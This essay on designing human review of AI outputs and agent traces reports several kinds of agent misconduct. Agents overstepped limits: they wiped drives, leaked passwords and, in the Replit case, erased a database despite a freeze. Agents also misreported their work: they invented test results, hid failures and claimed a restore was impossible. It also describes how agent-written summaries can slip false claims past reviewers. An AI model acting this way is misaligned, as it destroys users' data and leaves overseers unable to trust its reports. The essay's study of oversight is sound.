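People can also handle extra information badly when no AI is involved. The best-known example is a horse-racing experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic described to an audience of investors in 1973, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. He and his colleagues recruited eight expert handicappers, people who predict races from past performance. Each picked, from a list of 88 variables, the five he would most want for judging a race, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more.

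The experts then predicted real races, first with five variables and then with more. With five, they picked the winner 17 percent of the time, according to the course notes *Additional information*. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time. The experts expected to be right 19 percent of the time, which was close to their actual accuracy. With 40 variables, they still picked 17 percent of winners but expected to pick more than 30 percent.

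The average was flat, but individual results varied. Big Al (2020), in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, quotes Slovic as reporting that three of the eight handicappers got worse with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. With more variables, the experts also changed their rankings more often when they judged the same race a second time.

Eight people are very few, and each had chosen his own best five variables, so the other 35 were bound to be less useful. The experts also updated an earlier prediction at each stage, and some may have been reluctant to drop it. The experiment does show rather clearly that people's confidence is a bad guide to whether extra information has helped. An officer who asks for the full file and feels surer after reading it may be no more accurate. In three further studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2013), *Effects of amount of information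 on judgment accuracy and confidence*, also found that confidence rose more than accuracy did. Their explanation is that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. But when people estimate quantities and give a range for each, more information has sometimes made them less overconfident.

In other experiments, extra information made people less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime scores. Half of the participants also learned which teams were playing. Basketball fans became more confident when they knew the names, and believed that the names helped. But people who knew the names predicted worse, because they relied less on the statistics, which were better evidence, and tended to back familiar teams against the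 odds. In a version with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money. A fan can surely learn something from a team's name, so an ideal reasoner would have gained from it or at worst ignored it.

The most relevant experiment for the design of AI interfaces is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Across several studies, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's inputs and its prediction, while others also saw how much each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price. The model made large mistakes on a few odd apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The extra figures showed how the model reached these prices, yet the participants who saw them were *less* able to notice and correct the mistakes. The researchers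 suspect information overload. If so, the figures drew participants' attention away from the clue they needed, the strange number of bathrooms.

All these results come from adding material to a set of facts that was already sufficient, so they don't show that any given short screen is good. The handicappers kept their accuracy with five variables because experts had picked those variables. Five variables picked by a bank's software might have worked much less well.

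### Four ways to filter

A designer can reduce how much of the file the officer has to read without deleting any of it. The table shows four ways to do this in the bakery case, assuming that the bank's filter has wrongly given the hotel email a low priority.

| Method | What the officer sees | What becomes of the hotel email |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | A few facts and no access to the rest | The officer never sees it |
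| Ranking | Everything, with the most valuable items first or highlighted | An officer in a hurry stops before reaching it |
| Hiding until asked for | A few facts and a closed folder marked "Correspondence (14)" | The officer finds it only by opening the folder |
| Revealing in sequence | The accounts first, then, once the officer has recorded a view, the correspondence | The officer reads it, but after forming an opinion |

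Removing a harmful fact is the only method that fully protects against it, but unlike the other methods, removal leaves no way to correct the filter's mistakes. It suits items that should never change the decision, such as a second copy of the same figure. Removing the team names would have been right in Hall and colleagues' experiment, although the fans would have objected.

Ranking or hiding information keeps the whole file available to an officer who looks for it. But a person has to suspect something before looking, and a folder marked "Correspondence (14)" gives them no reason to. A label such as "mentions the loss of a customer" would, but a person or program would have to read the email first to write it. Hiding information in folders also helps a bank see whether its officers check it, because the software can record which folders they open.

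Showing information in sequence is useful when some of it is valuable but likely to colour how people see the rest. Forensic scientists have thought hardest about this, because their examiners have often known far too much about a case. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match some years earlier. The experts didn't know they had seen the prints before. The researchers told them that the pair came from a notorious error in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stuck to the original answer.

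DNA evidence can leave room for opinion too. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, gave data from a mixed DNA sample in a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about the case, had concluded that the suspect might be a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed. Twelve excluded the suspect, and four called the sample inconclusive. The 17 may have differed from the original analysts in other ways, such as their laboratory's rules, so context may not explain the whole difference.

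An examiner who has a clear print from a suspect can start to find its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. To prevent this, *Context management toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark alone and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner may still revise the first description, but has to record the change. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to other expert decisions. It recommends ordering information by how relevant and objective it is, and by how strongly it is likely to bias the person reading it.

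Some information is kept from the examiner entirely, such as whether the suspect confessed, even though it bears on guilt and might make the examiner right more often. The jury will hear about the confession anyway. If the examiner has already used it in judging the print, the jury will count it twice, once as a confession and once as a fingerprint. An independent opinion on the print therefore helps the final decision more than a slightly more accurate one that partly reflects the police file. A bank that wants its officer to check its credit model has the same reason to withhold the model's score at first.

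Most of the published evidence demonstrates the bias that unmasking is meant to prevent. There are fewer good measurements of how much unmasking improves accuracy in working laboratories. Slovic's handicappers are a reason for caution, because they also received information in stages and became more confident but not more accurate. Showing information in sequence keeps later information from influencing the reviewer's first judgement, but the reviewer still has to read all of it.

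Prosecutors have tried the same approach with race. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that strips police reports of details that would reveal a suspect's race, such as names, physical descriptions and neighbourhoods. A large district attorney's office used it on incoming felony cases. Prosecutors made a provisional charging decision from the redacted report, then saw the full file before making the final one. Readers had difficulty guessing a suspect's race from the redacted reports, and the rest of the account remained usable.

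Charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had expected this because they had found little sign that the office was already treating suspects differently by race. The trial therefore showed that prosecutors can work this way without much disruption, but it could not show that blinding reduces bias where bias exists. Since 2025, California has required prosecutors to do a race-blind first review of many cases, and some of its counties may offer a better test.

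The reason for removing race is different from the reason for removing a duplicate figure. A prosecutor may not use race, whether or not it would predict anything. Value of information can't identify facts like this, because it counts any fact that improves the expected result, including those nobody should use. A lender is also forbidden to use certain facts, and has to watch for stand-ins, such as a postcode that reveals the applicant's race.

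### When the label "AI" changes the answer

Even a single word about where a proposal came from can affect reviewers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI.

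The list of right and wrong answers determined the fair grade, so the label added no information. Still, when the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

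So the teachers accepted the AI's judgment more often than a colleague's when it was strict, but not when it was generous. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent. Their data fit this explanation only loosely, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when it was strict. The effect looked stronger among younger teachers and those comfortable with technology, but the subgroup estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

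The size of the remaining error may be more worrying than the effect of the label. The proposed grade was always 3 points off, and the screen showed everything teachers needed to correct it fully. Even when the harsh grade carried a colleague's name, teachers removed only a little more than half of the error on average. Just seeing a proposed grade seems to have kept their own grades close to it.

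The exercise doesn't show that every interface should hide the label, because it came with an answer key and real cases rarely do. Knowing that a summary comes from a language model also lets an officer look for the mistakes such models tend to make. A bank could show the source after the officer has assessed the content, or only where the two sources make different kinds of mistakes.

### Facts that no filter was built to expect

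The main objection to filtering is that whoever builds the filter can't know what the reviewer knows, or what will make the next case unusual. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who mostly favoured statistical prediction over expert judgement, gave the standard illustration in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may reliably predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. The formula's builders would not have thought to include broken legs, because they are so rare.

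The hotel email is a broken-leg case. Even the careful method of Guo and colleagues can't estimate its value, because the method needs many past cases in which the same fact was recorded. The bank records sales and missed payments, but not whether a hotel has stopped buying bread. It could estimate the average value of reading applicants' correspondence, but that average might be low because most emails are about delivery times, even though this email decides the case.

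Past decisions can also mislead the analyst. Suppose the bank's officers work for a year from short screens that leave out the correspondence. Their decisions can't reflect anything in it, so an analyst will find that the officers add very little to the model. The bank may then conclude that it can shorten the screen further, even though the short screens caused that finding.

The objection applies in practice to the radiologists, whose diagnoses improved with clinical history that the AI lacked for legal and practical reasons. Guo and colleagues similarly found that radiologists' written reports contained useful information missing from the predictions of all five AI models they studied. But people also think they know something that should change a prediction when they don't. The fans in Hall and colleagues' study were sure that their knowledge of the teams gave them an edge, and it cost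 them money. A reviewer's private knowledge deserves a place in the decision, but a reviewer's strong feeling of having such knowledge is only weak evidence that they do.

The proposed remedies are meant to let officers notice the unexpected without having to read all 46 pages. The simplest is to tell the officer what the AI left out. A line on the bakery's screen could read, "The 4 percent estimate uses the accounts and repayment record. It does not use 14 emails or the lease." This adds only one line and points the officer to the part of the file where a person is most likely to find something new. It also makes double counting less likely. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* recommends both displays that separate new information from old and AI systems that specialise in what people tend to miss.

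A screen can also flag unusual cases. A program could easily recognise that the apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom was unusual, even though it could not have worked out what the apartment was worth. Unlike a ranking by importance, such a flag works best where the model is least reliable, because models generally do worst on cases unlike those in their training data. But the program can only check inputs it has, so it would have missed the hotel email.

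Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. That radiologist would still see the patient's history, which is roughly the reverse of the bakery's short screen. This approach makes sense for X-rays, where the AI has a measured record on the same task. It is less useful to a bank that must have a person approve every loan, though the bank could still withhold the score from the officer when the model's confidence is low.

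A bank that has a second officer recheck a random sample of files can also measure what its filter costs, if that officer gets the whole file and plenty of time. Suppose the second officer decides differently in six of 200 files, and the bank values the better decision at $20,000 on average. The missing pages are then worth $600 per file, which the bank can compare with the cost of an officer's time. Because officers sometimes disagree even when they see the same information, the bank would need a second sample in which both officers get the short screen, and should count only the disagreement beyond that level. Six files are too few for a reliable estimate, but the bank can read them to see which pages made the difference.

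## How can an AI agent's work be condensed without hiding its errors?

The bank's model read a bakery's loan file that already existed, but an AI agent writes much of its own file. As it works, it produces a trace, the record of its steps, reasons and sources that the reviewer sees. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the trace of an agent that uses a web browser usually contains a plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources, and screenshots.

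Suppose someone asks an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The full trace may run to dozens of steps, most of them clicks and scrolls. In one step, the agent can't find the price of a child's ticket and uses an estimate instead. A reviewer who reads the whole trace may well skim past that step. A summary such as "looked up ticket prices, looked up pass prices, compared the two" leaves the estimate out and makes the work sound sensible. The estimate has a high value of information, but a summary of the main steps will usually omit it because guessing a number isn't a main step.

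### Three errands for a browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an interface from Microsoft for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save with aquarium passes over four visits. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

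The errors were small. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but even they did not reach the right answer.

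The researchers marked these attempts generously. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and Washington State residents have a separate rate, but the researchers accepted whatever the agent assumed about these details unless the participant had asked for something else. But they also chose errands that sometimes caused errors, so we can't use the failure rates to estimate how often such agents fail in general. No one did the errands without the agent, so the study can't show whether supervision helped.

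### Flowchart, citation or specification

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right on tasks it had already finished. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

| Summary | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
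|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | The answer and a short justification in prose, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants with the flowchart often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan much better than the execution.

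The specification focuses on the result instead. If the user wants a train fare for a Friday, the checklist includes whether the agent restricted its search to Fridays. The assumptions are choices that nobody specified but that affect the answer, such as a museum membership without guest passes. Participants liked the assumptions, and one preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. But others felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, which probably explains some of the extra time.

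These differences are suggestive at best. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The accuracy figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks, and they decided which tasks after the study had begun.

### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

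The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface, which the researchers built around the specification and linked to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

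| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary, which makes it possible to compare seconds with ratings. It is

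*g* = *J* × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) / standard deviation,

where *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate. When participants missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new interface. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.35, so the ratio is 0.88, and the correction lowers it to 0.85. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

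With so few people, the confidence intervals matter more than these labels. The interval for time runs from a very large reduction to a slight increase, so the study doesn't establish that the interface speeds up error finding, although that is the best guess. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain. The interval for confidence ratings just excludes zero, but it is probably too narrow because it rests on a few missed errors per person, and two ratings by one person are not independent evidence. It is also one of several comparisons, any of which could have excluded zero by chance.

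The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, participants also felt surer about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

The green ticks may be to blame, as the researchers suspect, because they filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly stated there that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a tick. The interface condensed the agent's account of its work rather than the work itself, which made false statements easier to believe.

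### Passing tests as a summary

Programmers often rely on an even shorter summary, a report that the code passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

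Participants failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they left the error in as when they fixed it. This is stronger evidence than the 12-person study provided that confidence is a poor sign of a good review. However, the rate of missed errors depended heavily on the task, with participants fixing the error 75 percent of the time in one task and 8 percent in another.

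In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the work beyond running the required tests, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But many of these checks could not have found the error. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance would not have come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not see what the evidence meant.

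A better summary would therefore list what the tests did not cover. "All checks passed; no check covers refunds" is hardly longer than "all checks passed", and it shows the reviewer where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems highlight untested requirements this way, but they did not test the idea. The approach also depends on a person or program correctly comparing the tests with the requirements.

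### Why a command is not enough to judge

Approval prompts condense the trace further, often to just the next command the agent would run. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all such prompts, perhaps partly out of inattention and partly because the prompts often lack the information they would need to refuse.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports about 13 agent products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. Agents wiped drives, overwrote source code with placeholders and leaked passwords. Among the reports of harm or attack with enough detail, 42 percent affected something outside the project the agent was working on, and 40 percent involved damage that the user could not fully undo. The collection shows how safeguards failed, but it can't show how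 often agents mishandle files, because people tend to post about disasters.

A prompt that displays a command without its effect is a weak safeguard. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Long commands can also make a small change hard to see. In one test, the researchers asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command the script used, which would have let the agent edit any other file in the same way.

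Reading an approval prompt more carefully doesn't always reveal the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting old build files and recompiling a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it deletes only the old build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The prompt is the same in both, so a reviewer can't tell from its text which project is in danger.

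### One command rewritten as its effects

Wu and colleagues also describe a project in which the agent wants to run `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The name suggests a script that checks the project's dependencies, meaning the outside software it relies on. Nothing in the command or in the user's request hints at a problem. When the researchers ran it in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network access, they could see what it did. A prompt based on that trial run might look like this:

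| Question | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Which files does it affect? | Reads `.env`, a file that holds passwords and keys. Changes no files. |
| Where does anything go? | Tries to connect to three outside addresses. The sandbox blocked the attempts. |
| Can you undo it? | No. Once a password has left the computer, you can't call it back. |

A reviewer doesn't need to know Python to see that a dependency check has no reason to access the passwords. The table also shows why a list of changed files wouldn't be enough, since this script changes no files and does all its harm by reading and sending data.

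The researchers' system, Caper, makes such reports automatically. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the sandbox, and records every request the command makes to the operating system. Then it reduces the record to a report of lasting changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of sensitive files. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason. The median size per command was 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record and 0.9 kilobytes for the report. The report also includes the number of events left out, which agent-written summaries rarely include.

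Caper's approver is a language model. To test it, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a file. They also built a safe version of each task, with the same request and the same command, but in which the command ran harmless code.

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
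| The same, plus effects predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver could prevent harm only by treating every command as suspect. A person who did this would soon tire of refusing harmless commands and start approving them. Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed ones, but they left the approver so uncertain that it still blocked most of the safe twins.

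These results may not carry over to people. With a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut wrongly blocked twins from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. That rise amounts to eight tasks and may be chance, or a tidy report may make an unskilled reviewer more willing to approve whatever it contains, much as the green ticks seem to have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also presents a system that shows users the effects on their files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, but a program answered those prompts, always with "allow". Researchers still need to test whether human reviewers catch more errors when they see effects.

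A trial run has technical limits too. The sandbox can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to block such actions before they leave the computer, and the trial can't show what would have happened next. A malicious script might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs for real.

### A record that the agent did not write

Mitchell and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop means something only if that person can "independently see into the loop". A trial run in a sandbox is one way to make this possible. In their view, current systems show the agent's processing as the agent describes it. But an agent's stated reasons may not be what drove its actions, and its reports may leave out failures. A reviewer who has only the agent's account can catch contradictions within it, but not a false statement that fits the rest. The reviewer may also come to adopt the agent's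 arguments. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend checking summaries of traces against the raw logs of the agent's actions.

The paper also warns that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easy to approve. Over time, agents could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the paper does not measure the effect in deployed agents.

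There is good evidence for the more basic claim that agents give unreliable accounts of what they did. In the reports of mishandled files that describe the agent's reaction, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, another 11 percent gave a false account, such as invented test results, and only 21 percent acknowledged the harm. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. These percentages come from cases that went wrong, so they don't describe ordinary work, but reviewers most need the truth in those cases.

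An agent's false account can also do harm by making an error look worse than it is. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts an incident on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then told the user that the data could not be restored, but the restore worked. A user who relied on the agent's account would have given up on recoverable data.

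The slides conclude that "the agent's own report is not evidence" and set out an approval procedure based on this. The agent first prepares the exact action without carrying it out. To publish a make-up quiz, for instance, it lists the course, the students, the opening and closing times, and a digital fingerprint of the questions. The person approves only that action, and the approval expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks that nothing has changed, and afterwards it compares the result with what the person approved. Approving a goal such as "fix the grades and notify everyone" would let the agent choose the grades and recipients later, without anyone reviewing them.

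A reviewer still has to be able to interpret an independent record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that, in tests, gave the agent itself a list of the changes after each command. The agent spotted and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, it saw the changes but took them for normal. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original source code, which the agent regarded as part of the job. The user could still have rejected the deletion, because the system held back all changes until the user accepted them. But the record could show only that the source code was gone, so recognizing the error required knowing that the user wanted to keep it.

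An independent record would help even less with the aquarium question, because the agent changed no files and sent nothing. Its mistakes were guessing a price and assuming that the family lived outside Washington. A log of the pages it visited would contain traces of both, but only a reviewer who already suspected them would know what to look for. Answers to questions therefore need a list of assumptions, each checked against the source pages where possible, while actions need a list of effects.

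### What a second view costs the reviewer

Producing the extra record takes little time or money compared with the time a person spends reading it. Caper's sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed and one and a half seconds to each one it blocked. The approver cost 1.9 cents per task with the effects report and 1.7 cents without it.

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025 suggest that experienced developers have little time to follow an agent's work step by step. The 17 developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One said that following and criticising every step is "not scalable if I have to move fast". They focused on settling the plan beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards. The reviewing still mounted up, because an agent might change something else while fixing a problem, so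 developers had to review the code again after each fix.

To keep up, the developers used shortcuts. Several judged the work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd, or trusted the agent when it used a library or programming language they didn't know. One developer noticed that agents sometimes gave wrong reasons for what they had done, perhaps 10 percent of the time, and sounded as confident as usual. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the developers varied their effort. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

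If Mitchell and colleagues' proposal required these developers to read a raw log as well as everything else, the developers would probably skim both. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think better tools are necessary but can't cure fatigue, so they also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding sheer output.

The second view would take less effort to use if it checked an assumption that reviewers already make. A developer who approved a plan to edit two files assumes that the agent edited only those two. Software could compare the plan with the record of what changed and show only the difference: "The agent also edited a third file, which stores the login settings." The developer could read that in seconds. Someone would still have to review the code, because the comparison wouldn't catch a bad edit in one of the two planned files.

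An organisation can also save full review for actions that are hard to reverse. UT Austin lets an agent read files and edit a local working copy without approval, provided it shows the changes. A person must approve the exact action for emails, grades and software releases, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. The developers already did something close to this by instinct, but they could skip live monitoring fairly safely because they mostly gave agents small tasks. An agent that works alone for hours can take many reversible actions that are tedious to undo together.

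At the bakery's bank, an agent could read the accounts and draft a loan memo without asking anyone. Before it sent an offer, the officer would see the recipient, the amount and a warning that the bank can't easily withdraw the offer once the owner accepts. That prompt would describe the action exactly, but it would also need to state that the agent had not read the 14 emails.

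## When does offering fewer options improve decisions?

An officer who has read the hotel email still needs a way to lend $40,000 instead of $80,000. A bank might leave that option off the screen because it believes that people choose badly from long lists. Psychologists call this problem choice overload. The best-known evidence for it is a 2000 study in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. According to OpenJDM's *Option Paralysis*, 30 percent of the people who visited the small display bought a jam, compared with 3 percent at the large one. In another of their experiments, summarised in AcaWiki's *When Choice is Demotivating*, students who chose from 6 essay topics wrote better essays than students who chose from 30.

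Later experiments were much less consistent. A 2010 meta-analysis of many experiments found an average effect close to zero, because longer lists hurt in some experiments and helped in others. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that longer lists are more likely to hurt when the options are hard to compare, the task itself is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to choose with little effort.

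Unlike a jam buyer, a reviewer such as a loan officer can't walk away without deciding, and some decisions are better than others whatever the reviewer's taste. A shorter list helps if it leads to more right answers, which depends partly on how often the list leaves the right answer out. Statisticians have a method for controlling how often that happens.

### Making a list that seldom misses

The method is conformal prediction, and it turns an AI's probabilities into a prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions that patients send in. Suppose an AI gives a probability to each of five conditions, and the clinic wants a list that contains the right one for 90 percent of patients. The software builds it in four steps:

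1. It takes 99 past cases with a known diagnosis that played no part in training the AI.
2. For each case, it subtracts the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. The result is an error score. If the AI gave the correct diagnosis 0.70, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose that this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis that would have an error score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of 0.15 or more.

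For one new patient, the AI gives psoriasis 0.50, eczema 0.25, a fungal infection 0.15, melanoma 0.07 and an allergic rash 0.03. The doctor sees the first three.

The new patient's correct diagnosis also has an error score, still unknown, which brings the total to 100 with the 99 old ones. If the new patient comes from the same mix of patients as the old ones, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. In general, with *n* past cases and an acceptable share of misses α, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

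This reasoning doesn't require the AI's probabilities to be accurate. A poor AI gets the same coverage as a good one, but needs longer lists. Length also varies from patient to patient. The list contains only one condition if the AI gives that condition a probability of 0.92, but all five if it spreads the probability evenly over five conditions. A doctor can therefore tell from a list of four that the case is hard, which a single answer would not show.

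### Longer lists miss less but help less

Suppose the doctor has to choose from the list. The doctor is then bound to be wrong whenever the list misses, so

success rate = coverage × accuracy when the right answer is on the list.

The figures below are invented, for a doctor who would be right 75 percent of the time alone.

| List | Coverage | Accuracy when the right answer is listed | Success rate |
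|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Long lists | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| Short lists | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Very short lists | 75% | 96% | 72% |

Doctors do better with the short lists than with the long ones, even though the short lists omit the right answer ten times as often, because they also remove more of the wrong answers that would have tempted the doctor. The very short lists omit the right answer too often. If a list includes the right answer 90 percent of the time, the doctor must choose it in more than 83.3 percent of the cases where it is listed for the list to help.

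A designer can show only the AI's first choice, which leaves the decision to the AI, show every option, which leaves it to the person, or show a list of some length in between. The best length must be at least as good on average as either extreme, because the designer can also choose the extremes. It may well be better than both, which is called complementarity. But the designer can find the best length only by measuring how accurately real people choose from lists of different lengths.

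### Must the reviewer choose from the list?

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people do better when they can choose an answer outside a list that is sometimes wrong. In the study, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. People were right 76.0 percent of the time without help, and the AI was right 84.8 percent of the time. With strict lists, people could pick only a listed category. With lenient lists, they could also click "Other" and pick any category.

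People did better with strict lists at every coverage level worth considering. With a well-chosen cut-off, they also beat the AI alone, achieving complementarity. On photographs that weren't too easy, people were more accurate with shorter lists, provided the right answer was on them.

The researchers explain the result by counting two kinds of case among people with lenient lists. Cases where the person found a right answer that wasn't on the list were always rarer than cases where the right answer was on the list but the person got it wrong. This explanation is incomplete because the second count includes people who picked a wrong answer from the list, which they could also have done with a strict list. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that people are bad at judging when to overrule the list and that a strict list helps by taking that judgement away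 from them.

But the participants had only the photograph, which the AI had too. An officer who has read an email that the model never received may have a good reason to click "Other".

### Lists that people may ignore

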